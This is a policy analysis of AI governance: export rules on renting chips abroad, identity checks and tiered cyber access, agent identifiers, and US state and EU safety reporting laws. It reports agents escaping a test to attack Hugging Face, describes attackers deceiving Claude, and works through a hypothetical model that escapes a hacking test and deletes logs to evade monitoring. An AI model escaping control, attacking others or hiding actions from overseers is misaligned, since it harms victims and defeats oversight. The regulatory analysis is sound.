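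A limit of 758 chips makes more sense for that purpose. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model, which uses 37 billion parameters for each token, on 14.8 trillion tokens. At about six operations per parameter per token, this took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, which 758 H100s could do in about four months. The same chips could also serve many users. Producing one token takes about two operations per parameter in use, or 7.4 × 10^10 for V3. Even at 10 per cent of their full speed, 758 H100s could produce about a million tokens a second, enough for 2,000 answers of 500 tokens each second.

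TPP is a measure of speed, so the threshold does not depend on how long a customer keeps the chips. A Chinese company that rented 700 H100s for five years would stay below it while doing about 4.4 × 10^25 operations. If the company rented 10,000 H100s for one day, the data centre's supplier would need a licence, although the chips would do less than a hundredth as many operations. Under Egan and Heim's threshold, which adds up operations over time, the long rental would matter more. A limit on speed is easier for a supplier to apply, because it can check an order against the limit on the day it ships the chips.

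The 12,000,000 TPP threshold applies to the total for all the covered companies at one data centre, or at several that are "linked". Two unrelated Chinese companies with 400 chips each would together exceed it. But one company could stay under it by renting 700 chips from each of ten independent operators, 7,000 in all. If it connected them to train one model, the bureau might argue that the data centres had become linked, since a digital connection between sites can be enough. The company would have less difficulty if it used each group of chips for separate experiments or to answer different customers. No operator would know about the other nine, which is the problem Egan and Heim hoped to solve by having providers compare their lists.

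Under this rule, suppliers and data centres would learn a lot about the owners of AI companies, but most of that information would stay with the suppliers and data centres. The bureau would see only what appeared in licence applications, reports on exempt customers and any records it requested. An American developer could rent 100,000 chips abroad without appearing in any of these, so the rule is of little use for registering American developers.

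In 2023, Egan and Heim advised against banning Chinese access to American cloud services, which a member of Congress had proposed. They argued that the United States can't control a chip once it is exported, while a cloud provider can see how much computing power a customer rents and stop the service at any time. They also argued that a ban would encourage China to build its own industry or rent from someone else. They proposed requiring a licence only for companies on the Entity List that wanted computing power above the threshold. The 2026 rule is stricter because it covers every company from the listed countries, though a licence is still possible.

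The United States has meanwhile loosened its policy on selling chips. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security began to consider individual applications to export chips such as the H200 to China, so a Chinese company may apply either to buy these chips or to rent them abroad. Egan and Heim saw the ability to cut a customer off later as the main advantage of the cloud, and officials would lose that ability if they approved sales more readily than rentals.

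### The dispute over legal authority

The bureau's powers come mainly from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which covers the export of goods, software and technology. The bureau had advised that a company renting out computing capacity does not send any of these to its customer, so the service was not subject to export rules. According to WilmerHale, cloud companies widely relied on this advice. The bureau calls its new rule "a logical extension of existing controls".

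The bureau has a fairly good argument when a supplier ships new chips. Export law has long allowed officials to refuse a sale because of what the buyer will do with the goods, and the supplier is plainly exporting something. The argument is harder when a data centre changes customers, because the chips stay where they are. The bureau treats the change as a "transfer (in-country)", a term the export regulations already apply to a change in how someone uses an item within a foreign country. A court would have to decide whether renting the same chip to a different company is such a change.

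The 90-day deadline has the weakest basis. An operator that has served the same Chinese customer since 2024 is neither importing chips nor changing their use. WilmerHale points out that the rule does not identify which prohibition the operator would break by continuing without a licence. The rule also does not define "significant" for these operators, although the bureau seems to mean more than 12,000,000 TPP.

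The bureau also claims that some rentals were already illegal. An October 2023 rule restricted exports of chips "for" a company headquartered in China. The bureau now says that this included chips for a foreign data centre where such a company was the only customer or used more than half of the computing power. Exporting 400 H100s to a data centre that rented them all to a Chinese company could therefore have broken the old rule, even though the rental would be well below the new threshold. If a Chinese company rented 1,000 H100s in a data centre that had 100,000, the rental would exceed the new threshold, but the company would not be the main user.

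Companies that broke the older rule, as the bureau now reads it, "should" report themselves. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), another law firm's note, calls the bureau's claims about past deployments significant but contestable. The National Law Review is harsher, noting that in 2025 the bureau had said it would not enforce restrictions that would limit such services to China. Companies must therefore choose between reporting conduct that a court might later find legal and risking a penalty if the bureau wins.

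The Bureau of Industry and Security's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), describes the rule as written "by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. Agencies don't usually say that others wrote their rules, and WilmerHale takes the wording as a sign that the government itself was split over whether to issue this one.

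Congress could settle much of the dispute by passing the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the government control remote access to AI chips and other technology. The bureau had urged Congress to pass the bill, apparently because it thought it needed the extra authority, and a company challenging the rule would surely cite this in court. The bureau could reply that it already had enough authority but wanted clearer powers. The bill had some support from both parties but had not become law by 18 November 2026. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first. A new law would give future licences a clearer legal basis, but a court might still have to decide whether the rentals of the previous three years were legal.

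## Identifying the people who use a model

A compute provider knows which company rents its chips, but it usually can't see who uses the model that runs on them. The platform that offers the model can identify users more easily, because its customers normally have accounts. How much the platform learns about them depends on what it asks for and how carefully it checks the answers.

### From an email address to a verified company

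Many platforms open an account for anyone with an email address. The platform knows only that somebody can read messages sent to that address, and a person can set up another in minutes. A phone number or payment card is harder to replace. The bank that issued a card has usually also identified its customer, although the platform can't see the bank's records.

A government identity document gives the platform a legal name and a date of birth. Because the document might belong to someone else, platforms often ask for a live selfie and compare it with the photo on the document. If the customer is a company, the platform can check that it exists, who represents it and who owns it, as a bank would.

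The customer's purpose is the hardest thing to verify. A passport can't show whether its holder wants to repair a bank's software or steal from the bank. The platform can ask for evidence, such as the bank's written permission, and then check whether the customer's requests match it.

Checking everyone this thoroughly would take a lot of time and money, and BlueDot warns that it could make access harder for some people and businesses. Most requests are harmless whoever makes them. Under tiered access, a platform offers a model with its usual safeguards to almost anyone, and relaxes the safeguards only for customers who provide more verified information about themselves.

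### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask for

OpenAI began verifying organisations in April 2025. A company that wanted to use some of OpenAI's advanced models through the API had to have someone present a government identity document, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations* (2025). Each document could verify only one organisation every 90 days. The analyst Avivah Litan told IT Brew (2025) that the check covered organisations, not individual users. OpenAI might therefore have seen an identity document for only one of the employees who shared a company's access.

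According to OpenAI's *API Organization Verification*, a business may now have to give its legal name, address, tax or registration number and intended use, along with official documents. OpenAI can compare these with public registers. A person can verify only one account or organisation, which makes it harder to return under a new company name after a ban. Applicants who fail keep the access they already had. OpenAI also occasionally asks ordinary users for an identity document.

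Anthropic already refused to serve customers in China and some other places, but a Chinese group could get around this through a subsidiary elsewhere. In September 2025 Anthropic therefore also barred any company more than 50 per cent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in those places. A software firm in Singapore with a 60 per cent owner in Shanghai would lose access, wherever its staff worked. A firm with a 40 per cent owner in Shanghai would pass the percentage test, but Anthropic could still refuse it if the owner controlled it in some other way.

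In April 2026 TechRadar reported that Anthropic would ask users for identity documents before they could use "certain capabilities" of its AI model, Claude. Anthropic may also ask for them during routine platform checks. According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, an outside company, Persona, collects and holds the documents and selfies, and Anthropic can look at them when it needs to, for example to review an appeal. A business has to provide its name, address and registration number, and an identity document for the person who applies. The required information does not include the business's owners, so Anthropic would have to find them in company registers or ask further questions to enforce the 50 per cent rule.

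### Vetted access to cyber capabilities

Tiered access has gone furthest in cybersecurity, because defenders and attackers often want the same help. In February 2026 OpenAI started Trusted Access for Cyber, which checked individuals' identities automatically and gave a few organisations less restricted models. It later added tiers for customers willing to prove they were defenders.

In August OpenAI reorganised the scheme, by then called Daybreak, around two levels of approval, Blue and Red. The table shows the access each level gave, at the end of November 2026, to five of the models OpenAI lists.

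| Model | No approval | Blue | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards, unless the organisation also has Red approval | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals, with a separate approval |

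The two levels differ greatly in what they allow. OpenAI gave its models a set of advanced hacking requests, such as getting past a login system, and counted how many they carried out. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports that the general-purpose GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5 per cent of them with its usual safeguards and 2.0 per cent with Blue access. GPT-5.6 Cyber, which is open only to Red customers, completed 95.0 per cent. This was an internal test of how often the models refuse, so it gives little evidence of whether the answers would have worked. But the results suggest that wrongly approving a Red customer would be much worse than wrongly approving a Blue one.

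Individuals can apply for Blue, but with a few exceptions only organisations can have Red. An individual must be at least 18, pass an identity check, pay for a subscription and sign in with a small physical device called a hardware security key. Identity checks establish who opened an account but not who is using it six months later. The key addresses this by preventing someone who has stolen only the password from signing in.

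Organisations may have to describe their security work and how they plan to use the model. Approved customers can use Daybreak only on systems they own or have explicit permission to test, and they can't pass their access on to their own customers. A separate partner programme lets vetted security vendors build the models into products they sell.

OpenAI used the same scheme for GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September, which was the first model it rated "Critical" for cyber capability. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra with the right tools can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Paying ChatGPT users were due to get Astra within days of the launch, but OpenAI restricted its most advanced cyber help, which it planned to offer first to a group of testers and later to Blue customers. Almost three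 months after the launch, most Blue customers were still subject to the standard safeguards.

In these cases OpenAI decides for itself who qualifies. The Next Web noted that the company's safety framework governs how capable a model is, not who may use it. With GPT-5.6, the US government took over part of the decision. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* reported that the model's first preview went only to organisations the government had approved, which for those few weeks was close to requiring a licence to use it.

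OpenAI acknowledges on its application form, *Request Daybreak Access*, that it does not expect vetting to prevent all misuse. It has also had to correct a fault in its verification process, revoke Blue access for the individuals affected and ask them to apply again.

### Whether identity checks stop misuse

Most public evidence about misuse comes from reports that developers choose to publish. Klyman (2024), in *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, compared the rules of 30 developers and found 127 different prohibitions, but the developers rarely explained how they enforced their rules. Their threat reports provide some of this information, but they tend to count campaigns or victims, and only sometimes accounts.

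In October 2025 OpenAI said that it had disrupted more than 40 networks of abusive users since February 2024. One case from June 2025 shows how little an account can reveal. A Russian-speaking malware developer signed up with temporary email addresses and used each account for only one conversation. OpenAI had no reliable name for the developer, but it could connect the accounts because the conversations were all about improving the same program.

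Anthropic's reports from 2025 describe similar investigations. In August it reported that one criminal had used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations and demand ransoms. In November it described a larger campaign against about 30 targets and attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers had told Claude that they worked for a security firm and were testing its clients' defences. Anthropic noticed the pattern of activity, then spent ten days working out how far the campaign reached and banning accounts as it found them.

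In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's answers and train their own models on them. This is the largest published count of such accounts. They had exchanged more than 16 million messages with Claude, or about 670 each, which would not be suspicious for one busy customer. Anthropic identified the companies from network addresses, technical details of the requests and information from other firms. It also tightened its checks on accounts for students, security researchers and start-ups, because fraudsters had used these most.

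In the same month, OpenAI described a single ChatGPT account whose user had asked for help with a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister. OpenAI linked the user to Chinese law enforcement based on the content of the requests.

Behaviour exposed the user in most of these cases, but account information can sometimes be enough. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that it had blocked North Korean hackers when they tried to open accounts, before they could send Claude any requests. It recognised them because it already knew the group, and it could not have told a criminal with no record from any other customer.

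Identity checks may still be useful. The reports cover only people whom the companies caught, so they omit anyone who gave up when a platform asked for a passport. Most of the accounts also seem to have belonged to users who had never faced a strict check, so their success is little evidence of whether one would have stopped them. A company that wanted 24,000 accounts would have found it much harder to get them if each had required a different person with a physical document and a matching face.

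A determined state could still obtain a smaller number of accounts. Anthropic's August report also described North Koreans who had used false identities to get remote jobs at large American technology companies, which normally check new employees' documents. Other users might borrow a real identity, take over a verified account or persuade a verified customer to help. A customer who honestly passes every check can still misuse the model afterwards.

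Knowing a user's identity is probably most useful after a platform has found abuse. A platform that knows only an email address can close the account, but the same person can open another. If it has verified who the person is, it can also refuse their next application, look for connected accounts and give the police a name. Platforms therefore need both verification and monitoring, and the published cases suggest that monitoring detects more abuse than verification does.

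### Making the checks compulsory

American platforms mostly decide for themselves which users to verify. BlueDot describes a proposal to require companies to verify their customers if their models have dangerous capabilities, such as in synthetic biology or hacking. These companies would also report suspicious activity to the police. A common rule would prevent customers refused by one company from going to a less careful competitor.

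China already has a broader rule. Since January 2023, services that generate text, images, audio or video have had to verify their users' real identities, for example through a phone number or an identity card. They must also act against illegal use by warning users, limiting their access or closing their accounts. Klyman explains that the EU's AI Act requires developers to disclose their rules on acceptable use but not to enforce them.

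The American bill that would affect the most users is the GUARD Act (*Guidelines for User Age-verification and Responsible Dialogue Act of 2025*), a child-safety bill that reached the full Senate in May 2026. According to Biometric Update, it would require everyone who uses an AI chatbot to have an account and prove their age with a government document or another reliable method. Companies would have to freeze existing accounts until their users prove their age. Many chatbot companies would then hold some proof of identity for ordinary users, which would put those users' privacy at risk. The law would do little to prevent serious misuse, because an adult planning a cyberattack would pass an age check.

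These checks are of little use when people reach a model through another business. Snapchat's chatbot, My AI, ran on an OpenAI model, but the people who talked to it were Snapchat's customers. The developer may have no contact with such users, according to the Center for American Progress' *To Implement AI Responsibly, Third-Party Deployments Must Require Safeguards* (2024). A user who saw a dangerous answer could report it to Snapchat, but Snapchat did not have to pass the report on to OpenAI. The Center wanted developers to require these businesses to give users a way to report problems directly to the developer.

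Another approach is to require businesses that build on a model to identify their own users, as Microsoft proposed in 2023 for sensitive uses. The developer need not receive the users' names. OpenAI's API lets a business attach the same code to all of a user's requests. Suppose a tutoring company has 50,000 students and one of them keeps asking how to make a nerve agent. OpenAI could block that student's code without cutting off the other students, and the tutoring company could look up the student's name if the police had a lawful reason to ask.

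This works only if the business is honest and competent. A dishonest one could give a banned user a new code every day. The developer could look for businesses whose codes changed unusually often, but it would again be relying on behaviour. Requiring the checks from every small business would also be excessive, since some use a model only for tasks such as sorting recipes. The case for requiring them is stronger for businesses that want relaxed safeguards. OpenAI simplifies the problem in Daybreak by forbidding approved organisations, other than its partners, to pass the access on.

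### Tracing an AI agent to a person

An AI agent may send thousands of requests to websites that have no relationship with its user or developer. If the agent starts to do damage, a website may see only a network address. *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), by Alan Chan and colleagues, proposes giving each running copy of an AI system an identifier that others could use to look up information about that copy.

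Each running copy of a model needs its own identifier, because the model's name doesn't show which copy caused a problem. Suppose 10,000 agents run on the same model and one of them sends false invoices. A bank that knew only the model's name could block all the agents or none. If each agent had an identifier, the bank could block the one responsible and find out whom to contact to shut it down. It could also check whether the agent held any safety certificate or had caused trouble before. Chan and colleagues thought identifiers were most worthwhile for agents that could have large effects, such as those that move money or contact people.

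An agent could give a false identifier, so the company running it would need to sign the identifier cryptographically. A website could check the signature without learning the user's name. The company would keep the name and release it to an investigator with legal authority. The system would still depend on websites turning away agents without an identifier, since otherwise criminals would leave it off.

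Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act would give large platforms a reason to check whether an AI agent's provider has registered. The bill, which Warner published in draft on 29 June 2026 and introduced on 21 July, covers agents that shop, post or manage accounts for consumers. The draft, *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026), would require online services with more than 50 million American customers to build special interfaces for these agents and admit them on fair terms. A company that offers such agents would have to register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, before its agents used the interfaces, and the services could refuse any agent whose provider had not registered.

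CyberScoop's *Warner bill would create federally vetted list for secure, trustworthy AI agents* describes a bill that would create a list people could use to establish human ownership of an agent. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal standards body, would choose or write technical standards for checking an agent's identity and registration. Agents would have to keep records of their actions and show them to their users on request.

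The FTC's list would identify providers, and an agent's credentials and records would link it to a particular user. Someone who ran an agent only for their own use would count as a provider and also have to register. The draft lets the FTC accept a provider's own statement that it complies, and gives the FTC or an approved certifier up to 180 days to evaluate it. If the FTC let agents connect in the meantime, a dishonest provider could operate for nearly six months before anyone looked at its registration.

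An agent could also avoid the special interface by controlling the user's browser and appearing to the website as the user. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) notes that the bill does not deal with such agents or settle who pays if an agent exceeds its instructions. The bill was before the Senate Commerce Committee when the firm wrote. Like the Remote Access Security Act, it will lapse if the current Congress does not pass it.

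The bill would not have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face. About 700 of OpenAI's agents took part in the attack, and they got in through security flaws instead of asking for access. An identifier might have shortened the investigation, however. Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July, and on 21 July OpenAI reported that its own agents were responsible. If every connection from OpenAI's test had carried a signed identifier, Hugging Face could have known whom to call as soon as it noticed the intrusion. But agents that escape a test can't be relied on to identify themselves. The network they run on would have to add the identifier, and the agents would have to be unable to remove it or connect by another route.

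### Models that anyone can download

None of these checks applies to someone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer. That person can also retrain the model to remove its refusals, and can run an agent on it without an identifier.

The site that hosts a model could still record who downloads it. Hugging Face lets a developer require people to log in and share their contact details before they download a model, and the developer can approve each request by hand. Meta has collected contact details this way for its Llama models. But a record of downloads becomes incomplete as soon as one person shares a copy. In February 2023 Meta gave the weights of the first LLaMA only to researchers who applied for them, and within about a week someone had posted them publicly. People also publish altered versions under new names. Klyman cites a count of more than 3,000 models on Hugging Face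 that used the Llama 2 licence, and someone who downloaded one of them would not necessarily appear in Meta's records.

Compute providers could record customers who rent chips to run open-weight models, but running these models takes little computing power. DeepSeek's V3 has 671 billion parameters, which take up about 671 gigabytes at 8 bits each. A single server with eight Nvidia H200 chips has enough memory to hold them. The server's total processing performance (TPP) is about 127,000, roughly 1 per cent of the limit in the November 2026 rule on remote access. Egan and Heim propose identifying customers who use as much computation as GPT-4's training did, which would take such a server about 200 years. To find the people who run open-weight models, providers would have to identify nearly everyone who rented a server, and they would still miss people running small models on their own laptops.

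Some companies also offer open-weight models through their own APIs. Like OpenAI, they have user accounts and can see requests, so a law on user checks could apply to them too. The checks would cover people who lack the hardware or skill to run a large model themselves.

Supporters of keeping records can argue that even incomplete ones are useful. Many criminals are careless, and an investigator who knows which model an attacker used might get a lead from a list of people who downloaded it. The host could also warn those people if someone found a dangerous flaw. Opponents can reply that a popular model's list would include a huge number of harmless people, while a careful attacker would get a copy elsewhere. For most models, the opponents' argument seems stronger. Recording downloads makes more sense for a few models with dangerous capabilities, but a developer worried enough to ask for names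 should first consider whether to publish the weights at all.

Open-weight models also limit how long user checks on closed models can be effective. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the best open-weight models were six or seven months behind closed models in cyber capabilities. If that gap persists, people could download a model comparable to GPT-6 Astra in about March or April 2027. BlueDot treats customer checks as a temporary measure while society adapts to a new capability, after which companies could offer it more widely. On that view, vetting Astra's users is worthwhile if defenders use the months before a comparable open-weight model arrives to find and repair the flaws it will be able to exploit.

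## The common safety standards that registration relies on

Officials can compare two companies' filings only if both companies measured the same things in the same way. Suppose one developer leaves reinforcement learning out of its training total, counts only incidents that injured someone, and gives its model a single attempt at each safety test. Its filing will look better than a more careful rival's, even if its model is more dangerous.

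According to the New York State Senate's text of the RAISE Act, the major developers already publish safety frameworks voluntarily, but not all of them provide consistent and sufficient information. The legislature gave this as a reason for the law, which calls for "mandatory, standardized, and objective disclosures". The law's requirements for computation and incidents come closer to that standard than its requirements for safety tests.

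### Counting computation

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both set a threshold of 10^26 operations, counting those used in the later stages of training. Illinois adopted the same definition in SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

The three laws do not say whether to count the computation that a developer uses to generate synthetic training data. A recital of the European Union's AI Act says that it counts. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 let a developer work out the total in either of two ways. It can multiply the number of chips by their speed, their running time and the share of full speed they reached, or it can use the size of the model and its data, as in C ≈ 6ND. The guidelines accept an error of up to 30 per cent.

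Suppose a developer uses 9 × 10^25 operations to train a model and 2 × 10^25 to generate training text. The European method counts both, for a total of 1.1 × 10^26. In New York, the developer could argue that the total is only 9 × 10^25 and that it has not trained a frontier model. A 30 per cent error in the estimate would matter too, since a developer that estimated 9 × 10^25 might have used almost 1.2 × 10^26. Such an error matters less in Europe, where the largest models are far above the threshold of 10^25.

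The states will not easily notice such differences, because developers do not have to include the amount of computation in their reports on new models. Each developer decides whether it has passed the threshold. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* advises companies to record their computing assumptions in a memorandum, which would at least give an investigator something to check. New York's office could issue a rule on how to count computation, but Davis Wright Tremaine notes that California gave its agency no such broad rulemaking power.

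### Defining an incident

The three states also share a definition of a "critical safety incident", which covers four kinds of event:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk, meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, materialises and does harm.
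- The developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in a test designed to provoke such deception.

Only the last of these covers a near miss. New York's law was broader before the legislature amended it. Mondaq's *New York Enacts RAISE Act For AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* describes the earlier definition, which included events that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. Aviation regulators collect reports of near collisions to learn from them before anyone dies, and the earlier definition would have let New York do something similar.

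The EU's AI Act defines a "serious incident" differently, to include death, serious harm to a person's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious damage to property or the environment, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. One death is enough, and so is serious property damage far below $1 billion. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI also sets a deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches that involve a model.

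In all four places, the developer is the first to judge whether an event qualifies. Davis Wright Tremaine advises companies to make sure their staff can tell a technical bug from a critical safety incident, since two companies might otherwise classify the same event differently.

### Testing for dangerous capabilities

Developers have not agreed on a method for testing dangerous capabilities, and the state laws do not prescribe one. Each large developer has to define its own thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk and explain how it assesses them. Anthropic introduced "AI Safety Levels" in 2023, and Google DeepMind introduced "critical capability levels" in 2024. OpenAI's framework uses the levels "High" and "Critical". No official table converts one company's levels into another's.

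Even two developers that used the same test could report very different results. Suppose a model has an independent 10 per cent chance of completing a hacking task on each attempt. A developer that allowed one attempt would expect a success rate of 10 per cent, but one that allowed ten and counted any success would expect about 65 per cent (1 − 0.9^10). Results also depend on the software tools the model can use, the time it has, and whether the developer switches off the safeguards that make it refuse harmful requests. Testing without safeguards measures what a thief who stole the weights could do, rather than mostly how well the safeguards work.

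The safety and security chapter of the EU Code requires every developer to assess four risks: harmful manipulation, loss of control, offensive hacking, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Developers must use state-of-the-art methods but can choose the tests. The American laws do not include manipulation among their catastrophic risks, so a company could test for it in Europe and leave it out of its American reports.

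Illinois requires large developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments in a machine-readable format. This will help researchers collect the results, but they won't be able to compare them unless developers state how many attempts they allowed and under what conditions. Developers must also explain how they incorporate national and international standards. One such standard, ISO/IEC 42001, describes how an organisation should manage its AI work, but it contains no test of whether a model can help someone make a weapon.

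### What developers have to publish and report

The table compares the main duties of large developers. Illinois uses the same revenue test for them as California and New York. The EU column describes the Code's safety chapter, which is for developers of models with systemic risk.

| | California | New York | Illinois | EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with frameworks and audits a year later | August 2025, when the AI Act's duties began |
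| Statement for a register | None | Every two years | Every year | None, but the AI Act requires notification |
| Safety framework | Published | Published | Published from 2028 | Sent to the AI Office |
| Report on a new model | Published by release | Published by release | Published by release | Sent to the AI Office by release |
| Incident deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days |
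| Incident reports go to | Office of Emergency Services | DIGIT | Emergency management agency and attorney general | AI Office |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | From 2028 | No, but outside evaluators usually test the model |

In the three states, a developer's framework must cover ten subjects, including the security of unreleased weights, the use of outside testers and the risks of internal use. The developer must follow its framework. This turns a company's own promises into legal duties, but lets the company decide how much to promise. A developer could break the law by missing a strict threshold when a lax one would have let it comply. New York and Illinois allow a developer to weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

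For a frontier developer with lower revenue, the report on a new model gives only the release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and any restrictions, and a way to contact the company. Large developers also summarize their risk assessments, the results, and the role of outside evaluators. Developers may redact trade secrets and information whose disclosure could threaten security, but they must describe the redactions and keep the full text for five years.

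Signing the EU Code is voluntary, but a developer that does not sign must still comply with the AI Act and show in another way that it does. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. The Commission receives fuller documents than the American states do, but the public sees less, because the Code requires developers to publish only summaries, and only where these are needed to reduce risks.

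Illinois's SB 315 takes effect on 1 January 2027. Large developers need a current disclosure statement from that day, so Illinois will have a register much like New York's. The incident-reporting deadlines and the basic reports on new models also begin then, since the law gives no later date for them. The duty to publish a framework begins on 1 January 2028. Audits begin on that date or 90 days after a developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later.

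### When a model escapes a test

Suppose a large developer is testing the hacking skills of an unreleased frontier model. On Monday 1 February 2027, the model exploits a flaw in the test network, reaches the internet and breaks into a software company in New York. It copies files and does $2 million of damage, but injures nobody. At 9 a.m. on Thursday 4 February, the developer learns that its model was responsible.

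The developer probably does not have to report this to any of the three states. The model escaped the developer's control, but nobody died or was injured. The laws list cyberattacks without human supervision as a possible source of catastrophe, but this one caused far less than $1 billion in damage. Exploiting a flaw in a network also does not obviously count as deceiving the developer. New York might first learn about the escape from the developer's quarterly summary of internal-use risks, and only if the developer had assessed it.

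If the model also deleted entries from the test's logs to hide its actions from staff, that could count as deceiving the developer to defeat its monitoring. The exception for tests designed to provoke deception probably would not apply, because this was a test of hacking. The developer could still claim that the episode did not show a materially greater catastrophic risk, but that would be hard to argue if the model had broken into another company unaided.

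If the event qualifies, the developer has until 9 a.m. on Sunday 7 February to report it to DIGIT in New York, and to the emergency management agency and the attorney general in Illinois. California allows 15 days, until 19 February, and the report goes to the state's Office of Emergency Services, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains. In New York and Illinois, the 72 hours begin once the developer has enough facts for a reasonable belief that an incident occurred, so it can't gain time by putting off a formal decision. But a developer that monitors its tests poorly may learn the facts later, which also delays its deadline.

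If the developer ran the test in Texas, it might argue that New York's law did not apply because the model was not operating in the state. DIGIT could reply that a model running commands on a New York company's computers was operating there. Illinois only encourages developers to report incidents involving general-purpose models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations.

The EU Code would require a report even if the model had not deleted the logs. A developer must tell the AI Office about a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that its model was involved, which here means by 9 February. If the model had caused serious and irreversible disruption to a power grid, the developer would have two days. However, it is unclear whether these duties cover a model that the developer has never offered in Europe.

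If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the state laws require the developer to tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. In New York, the developer must still file the 72-hour report as well, Infobae notes. The 24-hour duty applies only to critical safety incidents, which leaves an odd gap. If the model had shut down a hospital's network but no patient had yet been harmed, the developer would not, on a strict reading, have to warn the police unless the model had also deceived the developer. Most developers would surely warn them anyway.

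The incident rules in New York and Illinois also do not require a developer to warn a company that its model has attacked. Other laws might, for example if the model took personal data. The attacked company can report the incident to DIGIT through the channel for the public, but DIGIT must review only the reports from developers. It "may" review those from the public. A victim's report could arrive first, since Hugging Face noticed the July 2026 break-in before OpenAI did.

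### Who checks the developers and their auditors

In New York, the new centre at Binghamton University will work with DIGIT to review the frameworks, according to The Paypers. Neither New York nor California makes developers hire an independent auditor, although Mondaq reports that an earlier version of New York's rules included a yearly audit.

Illinois requires an audit. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment can't depend on the result. The auditor must have experience with specialists in the safety of frontier models, and may see all the material it reasonably needs, including unredacted documents. To protect secrets, the developer can make the auditor read these documents on the developer's premises and can limit note-taking. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and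 a redacted copy.

The audit covers whether the developer complied with the law's rules on frameworks and reports. It does not have to determine whether the model is safe. If a framework contains only weak tests and the developer runs them as promised, an auditor could find full compliance. The audit is still useful because outsiders otherwise have only the company's word that it follows its framework.

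In September 2026 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed AB 1405, which creates a state register of AI auditors, and SB 813, which sets out how independent organisations can assess whether AI systems comply with state law. AB 1405 includes standards for auditors' independence, transparency and integrity, according to CIO Dive, a news site for technology executives. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405* (2025), an analysis of an early version of the bill, describes an enrolment process run by the state's Government Operations Agency and minimum standards for audits under any state law.

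California will therefore register auditors but won't require yearly audits of frontier developers. Illinois will require those audits but won't have a register, and although a developer there could look for an auditor on California's list, SB 315 doesn't require this. Being on a list would also be limited evidence of an auditor's quality unless an official examined the auditor's work. Congress created such a system for accounting in 2002, after the collapse of Enron, whose auditor had approved its misleading accounts. A board registers the auditors of publicly traded companies and regularly inspects their audits.

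Baker Botts notes that the registered evaluators in Anthropic's draft bill would report imminent dangers to the Department of Commerce. An Illinois auditor instead reports to the developer, which then sends the state a redacted copy. The draft would give evaluators a stronger duty to the public, but a developer's staff might be less candid with them.

The federal government has so far relied on a voluntary agreement. Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that President Trump and six AI companies had agreed on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. Under the accord, each company monitors its models during training and deployment and tries to prevent them from hacking other systems in unintended ways. An internal team and an independent outside auditor or evaluator each check these controls and report to an independent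 committee of the company's board, which must ensure that the company fixes any problems.

This arrangement covers training as well as release, so it includes the stage at which the Hugging Face break-in occurred. But the accord does not appoint a common auditor or choose a testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out. The companies will meet regularly to develop standards. One company's auditor might try to break out of the company's test network while another's only read the written policy, and both companies could say they had passed an outside audit. A company could ignore the accord without breaking any law.

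### One standard or several

One argument for a single standard is cost. A developer that operates across the United States will file similar statements in New York and Illinois, and may have to report the same incident to three states on two different deadlines. In his December 2025 order, Trump complained of "50 discordant State" standards and called for a minimally burdensome national one. New York Governor Kathy Hochul also wanted uniformity, but at the level California had set. She said in her office's *Setting a Standard for AI Transparency and Safety* that New York's law created "a unified benchmark among the country's leading tech states".

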